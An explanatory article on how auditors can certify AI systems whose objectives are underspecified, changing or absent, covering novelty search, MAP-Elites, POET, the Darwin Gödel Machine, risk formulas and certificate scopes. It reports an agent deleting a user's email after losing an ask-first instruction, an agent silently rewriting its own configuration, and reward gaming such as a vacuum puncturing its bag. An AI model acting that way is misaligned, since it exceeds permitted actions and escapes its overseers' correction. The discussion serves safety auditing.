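# Auditing and certifying AI systems whose objective is underspecified or changes over time

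## What an audit certifies, and how an objective can be missing or move

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination against stated criteria, with evidence that someone else can check. Buyers, regulators and developers use audits to decide how far they can rely on a system. Most audits compare the system with a known target, such as the right answers to a set of questions or a purpose written into a contract. Some AI systems have a target that is largely unspecified or that changes after the audit. Others never had a target, because their designers wanted a process that keeps producing new things.

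Audits of AI systems with underspecified or changing objectives start from the same vocabulary as audits of boilers or payroll offices. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the terms of testing, inspection and certification, defines that vocabulary.

### An audit with a fixed target

Suppose a bank buys a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories, to sort customers' letters into complaints and everything else. Under the contract, it must sort at least 95% of letters correctly. In the standard's terms, the 95% is a *specified requirement*, a stated need or expectation. *Conformity assessment* is the demonstration that the classifier meets it. An *audit* is the process of gathering relevant information about the classifier and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the classifier fulfils the requirement.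 According to a note to that definition, the requirements are set before the audit so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information.

The auditor takes 2,000 letters that the vendor has never seen, has clerks label them, runs the classifier on them and counts how many of its labels match the clerks'. If it gets 1,920 right, its measured accuracy is 96%, with a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 2000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 95.1% to 96.9%, and the classifier passes by a small margin.

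This work is a first-party activity if the vendor does it, a second-party activity if the bank does it, and a third-party activity if a body does it that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the product. Certification is done by the independent body. *What is certification?* (2021), an explanatory page from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), quotes the standard's definition of certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that the requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's entry, including its warning that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. A usable certificate states its claim, its assumptions, and the version or period it covers. For example, it might cover version 2.3 of the classifier on English letters from retail customers.

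The standard also distinguishes verification, which can deal with claims about results already obtained, from validation, which can deal with the plausibility of claims about future use. Here, verification would cover the count of 1,920 correct letters, and validation would cover the claim that the classifier will do equally well next year. That claim assumes that next year's letters and classifier will resemble the ones in the test.

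In this example, accuracy is both the requirement the bank sets and the objective the vendor trained the classifier to achieve, but the two can differ. ISO/IEC call for a stated requirement, which can be detailed or general, but their definition of an audit does not require the thing being audited to have an objective. So an auditor can still audit a system without an objective, provided somebody states what the system must satisfy.

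### Intended, coded and learned objectives

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of objective. The *ideal objective* (the intended objective) is what the experimenter has in mind, including the usually unspoken wish that nobody comes to harm. The *explicit incentives* (the coded objective) are the optimisation pressure that the algorithm actually applies. *Agent incentives* (the learned objective) are what a learning agent produced by the search in effect optimises.

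The letter classifier's intended and coded objectives are similar, because the bank wants letters sorted well and training rewards accurate sorting. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a larger gap, in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The learned objective can also drift away from the coded one. They illustrate this with human hunger, which evolved because eating helped our ancestors survive and now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

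In open-ended search, a process meant to keep producing new and learnable results without a fixed end goal, the coded objective is often only a hypothesis about what will lead somewhere good. Evolution is the model for this kind of search. It produced intelligence, although its explicit incentive to survive and reproduce seems to encode nothing about intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, came from humans breaking away from that incentive, so a gap between coded and learned objectives can be desirable. Their argument rests on a single case, judged by the species that benefited from it, but it still counts against treating every departure from the coded objective as a defect in an audit.

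### Underspecified, changing and absent objectives

An objective is underspecified when several different behaviours satisfy it equally well on the available evidence. For example, two letter classifiers might both score 96%, one because it has learned what complaints say and the other because it has learned that most complaints arrive through the bank's web form, which is also true of the test letters. Both meet the accuracy requirement, but the second classifier's accuracy will collapse if the bank closes the web form. Similarly, on a clean test floor, a vacuum cleaner that has learned to clean behaves the same as one that has learned to raise its dirt count, until the second learns that it can use its bag to raise the count.

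A changing objective is one that somebody, or the system itself, alters after the assessment. The bank might decide in March that requests for refunds now count as complaints. The certificate would then cover performance on the old objective, even though the software hasn't changed. New users can have the same effect if they want something different from the people the auditor had in mind. A vendor's update instead changes the program while the bank's objective stays the same.

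An agent's objective can also be lost or changed through its memory, which is harder to see. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent that can act on a user's accounts. In one, the agent began deleting a user's email after the mechanism that compresses its working memory had discarded an instruction to ask first. The user's wishes had not changed. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that appended new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift for two weeks. The paper relays both incidents from outside reports, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

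Then there are systems whose designers leave out the final goal on purpose. How an auditor could approach them depends on how they work.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

The case for dropping the goal comes from Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*. A conventional search rewards candidates that look closer to the goal, and on some problems the way there first leads away from it. Fingers stuck in a Chinese finger trap come free only after their owner pushes them together, which seems to make matters worse. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. Their remedy, novelty search, rewards a candidate for being different from what came before:

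1. The designer chooses a descriptor, the features by which two behaviours count as different. For a robot in a maze it could be the spot where the robot stops.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate and records its descriptor.
3. It scores the candidate by the average distance to its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
4. It breeds the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores, and puts some candidates into the archive.

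*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the score as

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), b(vᵢ)), summed over the k nearest neighbours v₁ … vₖ,

where b(x) is the descriptor of candidate x. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 3. One that stops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away scores 0.2. Whether either got nearer to the exit plays no part. Implementations differ over what enters the archive: some add the most novel candidates and others a random pick, while *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) uses a minimum novelty that a candidate must exceed.

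In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search found robots that reached the end of a deceptive maze in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded getting closer. On a simulated two-legged walker, it produced controllers that walked significantly further. However, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that describing behaviours so that the algorithm can compare them is the hardest part, and that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. These descriptions therefore reflect much of the designer's intention, even where nobody has written down a goal. The reservoir-computing work used a separate database of explored behaviours because the archive alone was incomplete, so an auditor who asks only for the archive will miss part of what the search produced.

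MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) selects for performance again, but only among designs with similar features. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot designs. The user picks a performance measure, say speed, and some features of interest, say height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid of cells, such as one for tall, light robots and another for short, heavy ones. The algorithm fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a randomly altered copy of the design in it, measures the copy's speed and features, and finds the cell that matches those features. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower design, which the algorithm then discards.

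Suppose the tall light cell holds a robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second. A new tall light robot that moves at 1.4 replaces it. A short heavy robot that moves at 0.5 still gets a place if its cell was empty, although it is slower than every other robot in the archive. Each occupant is called an *elite*. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) defines an elite as the best individual found so far in its niche, so a better design may still exist. An empty cell may mean that a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible, or that the search failed to find one. Mouret and Clune warn of both possibilities.

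### POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Novelty search and MAP-Elites vary the solutions and leave the task alone. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks change as well. POET keeps a list of pairs, each with an environment and an agent that is learning to cope with it. In their experiment the environments are obstacle courses and the agents are neural networks that steer a two-legged walker. The list begins with one untrained network on flat ground, and the algorithm then works as follows:

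1. At intervals it generates new courses by randomly altering the obstacle settings of existing ones. Only courses whose agents already score at least 200 may have offspring. From 512 candidates it rejects those on which the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
2. At every iteration it trains each agent a little further on its own course.
3. At intervals it tries agents out on one another's courses, and replaces the resident agent wherever a visitor does better.

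A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. POET solved courses with wide gaps, with rough ground and with high stumps. The same optimiser, starting from scratch on each course, had best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively in five attempts per course. The agents trained from scratch had learned to freeze in front of an obstacle, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses none.

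The pass mark stays at 230 while the courses change, so "the agent passed" has little meaning unless the course is specified. POET stores the random seed of every course, so an auditor can rebuild the exact one. There is also no agreed general measure of open-ended progress over the whole run, a gap that *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up work, lists among the obstacles to judging the original.

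*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to programs that rewrite themselves. Its name refers to a theoretical machine that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial, but this system uses testing instead of proof. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. The system then repeats four steps.

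*Choosing a parent.* The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a fraction α of its benchmark tasks and has n children still able to edit code gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become a parent. Even an agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05.

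In this self-modifying system, a separate language model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code to create the child.

During evaluation, the child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repair jobs, the strongest agents attempt another 140.

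*Archiving.* Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whether or not it beats its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score reached 39.7% when Zhang and colleagues always derived new agents from the current best one, and 23.0% when they kept only the newest agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, which fits the researchers' claim that poor intermediate versions can be worth keeping. They report repeated runs only for a second, cheaper benchmark, Polyglot, so the exact gaps on SWE-bench are somewhat uncertain.

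### Open-endedness as a relation to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of open-endedness that later work most often borrows. A system is open-ended, for a given observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stopped learning today would find later ones increasingly hard to predict. They are learnable if an observer who keeps studying them gets better at predicting later ones.

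A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition because once the viewer has learned that it is uniform noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated kinds of noise fails the learnability condition because past channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E be the average over any randomness in the system.

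Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The error measure ℓ determines which features of a product matter, and Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose it without any knowledge of the system. The choice of observer matters as much. In their example, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien expert, who already knows them. An auditor who examines a system at time t and then leaves is an observer who has stopped learning. If the system is open-ended for that auditor, it will keep producing things that the auditor would have predicted less accurately than earlier ones. Those later products are not necessarily more harmful, because prediction error does not measure harm.

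Taken literally, the conditions for open-endedness must hold forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow for finite open-endedness, where they hold only up to some horizon. For AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, they put the horizon at about a month of training, after which novelty levels off.

Their other main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It qualifies as open-ended because it kept finding ways of playing that defeated people who had studied its earlier versions. Yet its objective, to win at Go, was about as fixed as an objective can be. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition but also write that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective. AlphaGo shows that a system can keep surprising its observers and still have a target that an auditor could check.

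### What stays fixed

Real systems that carry the label "open-ended" usually hold a good deal constant.

| System | What the designers fix | What the run changes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter classifier | Categories, accuracy measure, program | Nothing, until the vendor updates it |
| Novelty search | Descriptor, distance measure | Candidates, archive |
| MAP-Elites | Performance measure, features, cells | The occupant of each cell |
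| POET | Reward formula, obstacle types and their maximum sizes | Courses, agents |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model, benchmarks, archive rules, parent selection | The agent's own code |

In the 2019 POET experiment, a course can vary only in its stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, each with a ceiling, although the paper's subtitle describes the environments as "endlessly" generated. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its tools and working methods, but it cannot change the rules by which the archive admits agents and selects parents, and it is scored on fixed benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that those benchmarks reflect an agent's ability to improve itself. The benchmarks are therefore a coded objective standing in for an intended one, which is a familiar situation for an auditor.

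The cases therefore lie on a scale from the classifier to a system that could revise its own tests and selection rules. Sheth and colleagues describe a similar continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, and place assistants with long-term memory partway along it. A single scale is a simplification, since AlphaGo combines a fixed goal with open-ended play, while an assistant with memory can change what it pursues without inventing anything. A system's position can also change. Zhang and colleagues propose extensions that include letting the Darwin Gödel Machine retrain its own language model, making its archive and selection rules modifiable, and evolving the benchmark tasks alongside the agents. Together, these extensions would leave nothing in the middle column of its row fixed.

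## Choosing what to certify and which usual criteria still apply

An auditor has little to test against when nothing about a system is fixed, and most lists of audit criteria assume that something is. In a typical list, *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), the European aviation safety agency EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, representative data and configuration control (tracking which version of each part is in use). Configuration control makes sense for any system, but most of the other items require someone to have stated the intended function first.

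| Criterion | What it assumes | Objective underspecified | Objective changing | Objective absent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or regret | Someone knows the right answer or the best score | Rival behaviours score the same | Old answers become wrong | Nothing to score against | Several independent judges, or a named baseline |
| Convergence and optimality | One stable measure ranks all candidates | The search may settle on the wrong behaviour | It may settle on an old optimum | Settling means the search has stalled | "Best of those tried", with the list |
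| Traceability to requirements | Every part serves a written requirement | A part fits several readings of the requirement | Links lead to withdrawn requirements | No requirement to link to | A record of each output's parents, tests and admission |
| Test coverage | Requirements yield a finite list of cases | Tests miss the cases that separate rival behaviours | The list goes out of date | No list exists | Coverage of tools, permissions and fixed limits |
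| Robustness | Someone knows which behaviour should persist | The wrong behaviour may be stable | Stability preserves outdated behaviour | The search rewards change | Tests of whether limits hold under disturbance |
| Reproducibility | People agree on what counts as the same result | Repeat runs score alike but behave differently | A rerun may use another target | Runs may diverge by design | Replay from records, and the spread across repeated runs |
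| Representative sampling | Later cases will resemble the sample | The sample may not separate rival behaviours | Cases or their labels shift | The process leaves the sampled range | Repeated samples, and a cap on unfamiliar outputs |
| One-time validity | The target at the audit stays in use | Later cases may expose the wrong reading | The certificate covers the old target | Later products may differ in kind | An expiry date and a list of changes that end the certificate |

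### Accuracy, regret and optimality

Accuracy requires a right answer for every test case. Regret is the gap between a system's score and the best score it could have got, so computing it also requires knowing the best score. If the best possible classifier would sort 98% of the bank's letters correctly, one that sorts 96% correctly has a regret of 2 percentage points. When the bank changes its categories, an auditor can still compute regret against the categories in force on each day, provided the bank recorded the change. Regret doesn't apply to a novelty search, because the search has no target score.

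When nobody knows the right answers, auditors can compare the system with whatever it would replace. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, often claim only that the AI system is no worse than a baseline. They add that many of those baselines were never formally certified. The comparison also needs a measure. A bank can compare how often its clerks and its software misinform customers, but those error rates don't show whether the software writes good letters.

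Several judges can stand in for a right answer, but the result depends heavily on which judges are chosen. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited a program that designs RNA sequences meant to fold into shapes with crossing bonds. The judges were programs that predict how a sequence will fold, and they make mistakes. The design program solved 43 of 60 targets according to the predictor it had optimised against, but only one when three predictors had to agree. A stricter test could still recognise better designs. On the same 43 targets, a predictor that the design program had never used confirmed 26 designs from a conventional solver and only 2 from the program. The paper acknowledges that its three predictors share physical parameters, so all three could be wrong together.

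They report six separate findings instead of a pass or a fail. One is that the program performed no differently from an undirected search on a matched budget, which a single pass mark could have hidden. They also name the verifier beforehand and lock each candidate with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, before running the outside predictors on it. This stops a developer from picking designs that happen to score well on those predictors, but the program can still overfit to the judge inside its own loop.

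*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) proposes specifying a procedure instead of a metric. The procedure sets out who takes part in a decision, how they reach it, and what counts as evidence of harm. In the paper's example, a platform's AI maximises user engagement and ends up promoting divisive content. Engineers, outside researchers and affected users who met regularly could notice that engagement had become a bad measure, even while it kept rising. An auditor can check that the meetings took place and that the right people attended. This is a weaker finding than 96% accuracy, because the participants can follow the procedure and still approve a bad system.

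*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) separates three claims of optimality: that a candidate is the best the run visited, the best it could have reached, or the best that exists. A complete list of evaluated candidates with their scores supports only the first. To claim the best that exists, a developer must show that the search covered every possibility, that the optimum was within the search's reach and was found, or that nothing outside that reach could do better.

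Shu's benchmark has 101 candidates per problem, few enough to compute the true optimum. A method that made only local improvements found it in 20.5% of trials. Its success rate was 98.7% when the search started in a good region and zero when a barrier separated it from the best region. Most of the methods Shu tested were almost perfectly stable under small disturbances, so a stable result may still be poor. The benchmark is a toy, but the distinction between what a search visited and what is best is logical and doesn't depend on the benchmark.

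An elite in a MAP-Elites archive is likewise the best solution the search has visited in its cell, according to one named measure. Convergence is a bad sign in an open-ended search because it means the search has stopped producing new things.

### Traceability and test coverage

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the full traceability that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires for the most critical programs. Developers must link every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the developer even if it works.

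Nearly everything in a MAP-Elites archive would fail that test, because the designer asked for fast robots of various heights and weights but did not specify the particular leg that appears in a given cell. With neural networks the problem is more general, because an engineer cannot point to the weights that implement a particular requirement. Zietsman quotes European aviation guidance, in which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

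Zietsman would therefore apply the demand to the documents that govern an AI system, such as an agent's prompt. For every claim, the document should state what evidence would confirm it. This is feasible because the document does not change while the auditor reads it. However, Zietsman is promoting a framework for judging such documents, and a well-formed prompt does not prove that the agent behaves well.

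For an output, an auditor can ask for its lineage, meaning the chain of parent versions it descends from, along with the tests each parent passed and the rule used to admit it. The lineage shows how the robot's leg came about, but not that anybody wanted it.

Test coverage depends on the same list of requirements. With a test for each of 40 requirements, an auditor can report full coverage. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, so a list drawn up beforehand will miss things. The auditor can still cover every tool the system can call, every account it can open and every limit it must respect, because those lists are finite. For the two letter classifiers that both score 96%, the most useful extra tests are those on which they would disagree, such as complaints that arrive by post.

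### Robustness and reproducibility

A robustness test disturbs the input and checks that the behaviour stays right, so the tester has to know which behaviour is right. The classifier that relies on the web form may cope with misspelt letters and still fail when the form closes. Once the bank counts refund requests as complaints, a classifier that keeps to the old categories under disturbance is robust but wrong. Novelty search rewards behaviour for being different. In all these cases, an auditor can still test whether a limit holds under disturbance, such as whether an agent that must ask before deleting email still asks when its working memory is nearly full.

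Sheth and colleagues count poor reproducibility among the particular problems of open-ended systems, since small differences early in a run can grow into large ones. The lack of an explicit training objective, which they partly blame, is a doubtful cause, because a novelty search has no goal but still produces the same archive when rerun in a deterministic simulator with the same code and random seed. Unrecorded randomness, a live environment or a model that its vendor has changed will prevent a replay. An auditor can ask for records complete enough to rule these out.

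A replay explains one result but doesn't show how typical it was. To test this, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, copying its state into several independent runs with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. If the copies keep producing the same kinds of output, the auditor has some grounds for predicting what another copy would produce. If their outputs vary widely, a certificate for the process would overstate how predictable it is, and the auditor should certify individual outputs instead. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest no limit for acceptable drift. Repeated runs matter even for a fixed task. Chen and colleagues found that random variation between runs of their program was about as large as the effect of the method they were testing.

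### Sampling and one-time validity

The bank's test relied on next year's letters resembling the sample. An open-ended search is designed to produce outputs unlike its earlier ones, so a random sample of its archive taken in October describes the archive only as it was then. The auditor can repeat the sample at intervals and keep separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar outputs.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as robots and vehicles, also calls certification based on a single snapshot before deployment a poor match for systems that change. It proposes tying each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which the evidence holds. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each piece of evidence a validity period that ends early if something the evidence depends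 on changes. It also treats a safety measure, such as adding human review, as a new claim that needs its own evidence.

Aviation already has rules of this kind for software tools. According to Zietsman, the standard DO-330 lets a developer reuse an approved tool if neither the tool nor the setting it is used in has changed. If only the setting changes, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, what to requalify depends on an impact analysis. A small change can require requalification if it alters how the tool's output relates to the certification objectives, and a large change may not require it. An auditor can apply these rules to a system whose objective changes, but only if the certificate's claims stay the same.

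Gasser and colleagues would put an expiry date on the tests too, because developers learn to optimise for any test that lasts.

### Criteria that do not depend on the objective

Limits on resources and access still apply in all three cases. An auditor can check that a program makes at most 1,000 model calls a day, or that it holds no password for the payment system, without knowing its objective. An auditor can also check rules that apply whatever the system is doing, such as "send nothing to a customer without a clerk's approval". Lee and colleagues treat constraint-based claims as a separate type, alongside claims about what a system can do.

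These limits work only if the system cannot remove them. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's email had lost its instruction to ask first, whereas a permission setting outside its memory would have survived. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents in which the security check runs outside the self-improvement loop, so learning updates cannot alter it. The loop stops and calls in a human after five iterations or three times its budget. These are the developers' own claims, so an auditor should try to push the loop into a sixth iteration.

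Provenance (the record of where each output and component came from) and logs of what the system did are also still useful criteria. When the OpenClaw agent rewrote its own configuration file, anyone reading a log of changes could have seen the first addition the next morning.

The records also need protection. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes cryptographically verifiable public logs for withdrawn certificates, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. Such a log can reveal later tampering, but not whether the first entry was true. As Zietsman notes, DO-178C requires evidence to demonstrate the property for which the developer cites it, and intact logs alone do not meet that standard.

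A system can meet every criterion of this kind and still cause harm. For example, software can write misleading letters while staying within its budget, logging each letter and never touching the payment system. The auditor therefore also needs a claim about harm, and that harm can change as the system's outputs change.

### A safety certificate that fails over time

Sheth and colleagues put this problem into a formula. Let h(A) be the harm from an output A, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of an output that will appear at a later time t′ is

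Rₜ(A at t′) = E[h(A at t′) | Mₜ],

the average harm the observer expects, given that knowledge. The output counts as acceptably safe if this is no more than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if there are times t < t′ < t* with

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t*) > ε.

An output soon after the audit is safe enough, but a later one is not. Both estimates use the observer's knowledge at time t, so the observer who passes the earlier output can already tell that the later one will be too risky. Such a certificate expires on a predictable date, which the auditor could have printed on it.

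The OpenClaw incidents took people by surprise, and a surprise needs a different formula. The observer first judges the later output safe and then, at some time s between t and t*, learns enough to judge otherwise:

Rₜ(A at t*) ≤ ε and Rₛ(A at t*) > ε.

If an auditor forgets nothing and their probabilities are well calibrated, today's estimate Rₜ equals the average of the estimates that might replace it. The chance that a later estimate reaches the limit ε is then at most Rₜ/ε. For example, if today's estimate is 0.1% and the limit is 1%, the chance is at most one in ten. But nobody can check whether an auditor's probabilities are well calibrated for kinds of output that don't exist yet.

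Novelty, which measures only prediction error, need not lead to either kind of failure. A program could compose ever less predictable piano pieces without harming anyone. A machine with a brake that wears out at a known rate will cross the threshold without doing anything novel. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this for alignment, where they use the same formula but measure misalignment instead of harm. They write that the failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires a notion of human values. The safety version likewise requires a separate reason to expect the unfamiliar outputs to be harmful.

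The formula also applies to each output separately. If each output has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, none breaches a 1% limit, but 10,000 of them will cause about 50 harms. A certificate should therefore state how many outputs it covers.

Suppose the bank now runs a generator that drafts replies to complaints and keeps an archive of varied drafts. A draft is harmful if it misinforms a customer about their rights. Known kinds of draft do this 0.1% of the time. A new kind, which offers a cash settlement, does it 10% of the time. The certificate allows 1% overall. If the new kind makes up a share p of the output, the overall rate is

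0.1% × (1 − p) + 10% × p.

The rate reaches 1% when p = 0.9/9.9, or about 9.1% of drafts. It is about 0.6% at a share of 5% and about 2.1% at a share of 20%. If the share starts at 1% and doubles every month, the certificate fails early in the fourth month.

An auditor who knew both harm rates and the growth could have calculated that date at the start. Sheth and colleagues' formula describes this case. An auditor whose sample predates the settlement offers would estimate a harm rate of 0.1% and might learn of the problem from customers. If the new kind had caused harm only 0.05% of the time, its spread would have made the output safer.

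Usually nobody knows the harm rate of a kind of draft that has not yet appeared. If the auditor assumes the worst, 100%, the same calculation allows unfamiliar drafts a share of 0.9/99.9, or about 0.9%. The generator must hold back any unfamiliar drafts beyond that share until somebody has examined them. The auditor can check this cap now instead of relying on a forecast. The cap works only if the software recognises unfamiliar drafts. If the descriptor covers only length and tone, a new kind of draft, such as a settlement offer, will pass as familiar when its length and tone are ordinary.

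### The claimed trade-off between speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems face an "impossible triangle" of speed (how fast the system produces new outputs), novelty (how original those outputs are) and safety (whether the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm). Improving any two, they write, necessarily degrades the third. If that were true, an auditor could presume that any system that had become faster and more original had also become less safe.

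Sheth and colleagues support the claim with one example and no proof. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its community registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures don't test the claim. The number of users measures adoption, and the paper gives no vulnerability count for a slower-growing registry or for this one before it grew. A large new collection of unoriginal software might have just as many vulnerabilities.

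The strict version is also easy to contradict. If a search spends half its time on near-copies of things it has already found, a filter that removes them makes it produce new things faster and makes its output more original on average, without reducing safety. At most, the trade-off could hold for a system that had already used up such easy gains.

A weaker version is plausible. If the bank's reviewers can examine 200 drafts a day and the generator starts producing 400, half must wait or go out unexamined. If the drafts also become stranger, each takes longer to examine. But the bank can hire more reviewers or screen drafts automatically, so the limit depends on its reviewing capacity as well as the generator.

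Ecoffet and colleagues treat the tension between creativity and control as unresolved. Breeders can produce tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer an evolving population without stopping it. But cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the original problem. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how much a search loses by avoiding dangerous regions, and suggest a benchmark in which a novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. Running this benchmark at several speeds would provide better evidence about the triangle than OpenClaw does.

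*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims to show theoretically that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human intervention and unchanging safety. Speed is not one of these conditions, so the result does not support the triangle even if it is correct. An outside auditor with the power to correct the agents would also end the isolation the result depends on.

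Sheth and colleagues advise developers to state explicitly how they balance creativity, control and safety in each application. This advice doesn't depend on the triangle. For an auditor, part of the developer's statement is the choice of what to certify.

### Four things an auditor can certify

| Object | What the certificate states | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | This draft meets the stated requirements | One examination per draft | Every other draft |
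| Archive | The drafts stored on a given date meet the stated requirements | Examining all of them, or a sample | Anything added later |
| Generating process | Drafts made under a fixed configuration stay within a stated harm rate | Many runs, and checks that conditions still hold | Drafts made after a change of configuration |
| Change procedure | No change takes effect without passing the stated checks | Auditing the checks and protecting them from the system | Whether the resulting system is any good |

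A certificate for a single output is the safest to give, because the output stays the same whatever the generator does next. A change in the law can still make a certified draft wrong. Each draft has to be examined separately, so at ten minutes each, an archive of 5,000 takes about 833 hours. Certifying single outputs therefore suits a search that produces a few valuable results, such as drug candidates, which people will test one by one anyway.

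Certifying an archive takes less work if the auditor samples it, but the certificate then makes only a statistical claim. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an archive of 5,000 drafts contains about five harmful ones. A clerk who picks one of those five can misinform a customer even though the certificate is correct. An archive's variety is harder to measure than its error rate, because what counts as variety depends on the descriptor.

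Certifying the process that generates the drafts covers drafts nobody has seen, which is what the bank wants if drafts go out without individual review. This requires that the process not change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the behaviour of systems that keep learning after they reach the market "non-stationary by design". It suggests research into monitoring that informs periodic reassessments, instead of complete recertification. The auditor could certify a frozen configuration of the bank's generator for three months while letting the archive grow.

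If the generator rewrites its own code, the procedure for accepting changes may be the only part that stays fixed. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) accordingly treats safety as a property of each transition between states. It calls for one check when the agent adopts an update and another when it later uses what it stored. A note in an agent's memory that was harmless when approved can do damage months later in a task nobody anticipated.

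A certificate for the change procedure covers the system furthest into the future but gives the least assurance about any particular output. It also inherits the flaws of the evaluator, which is the test, code or model that scores candidate changes. An evaluator that rewards confident wording will keep approving changes that make the drafts more confident. The procedure needs a stated error rate for accepted changes, and the law may require a fresh assessment of some changes even when the procedure is certified.

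The procedure includes people, so an auditor of the bank's generator would ask who can overrule a failed check and look for cases where somebody did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for audits of leading AI developers to cover internal use of AI systems, information security and how companies make safety decisions, as well as the products on sale.

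The four certificates can support one another, but none replaces another. A sound procedure can still admit a bad draft, and a good draft does not show that anyone controls the process that produced it. The bank could sensibly combine a fixed limit on access, a three-month certificate for the generating process, and individual examination of any draft that offers money.

### A sample scope statement

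A scope statement for that three-month certificate might begin:

> From 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, at most 1% of the drafts that generator 3.1 releases to clerks will misinform a customer about their rights. The certificate covers up to 20,000 drafts. Unfamiliar kinds of draft may make up at most 0.9% of those released. The generator cannot contact customers.

It would then list the parts on which the claim depends and the people or programs that can change them.

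| Component | Who may edit it | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
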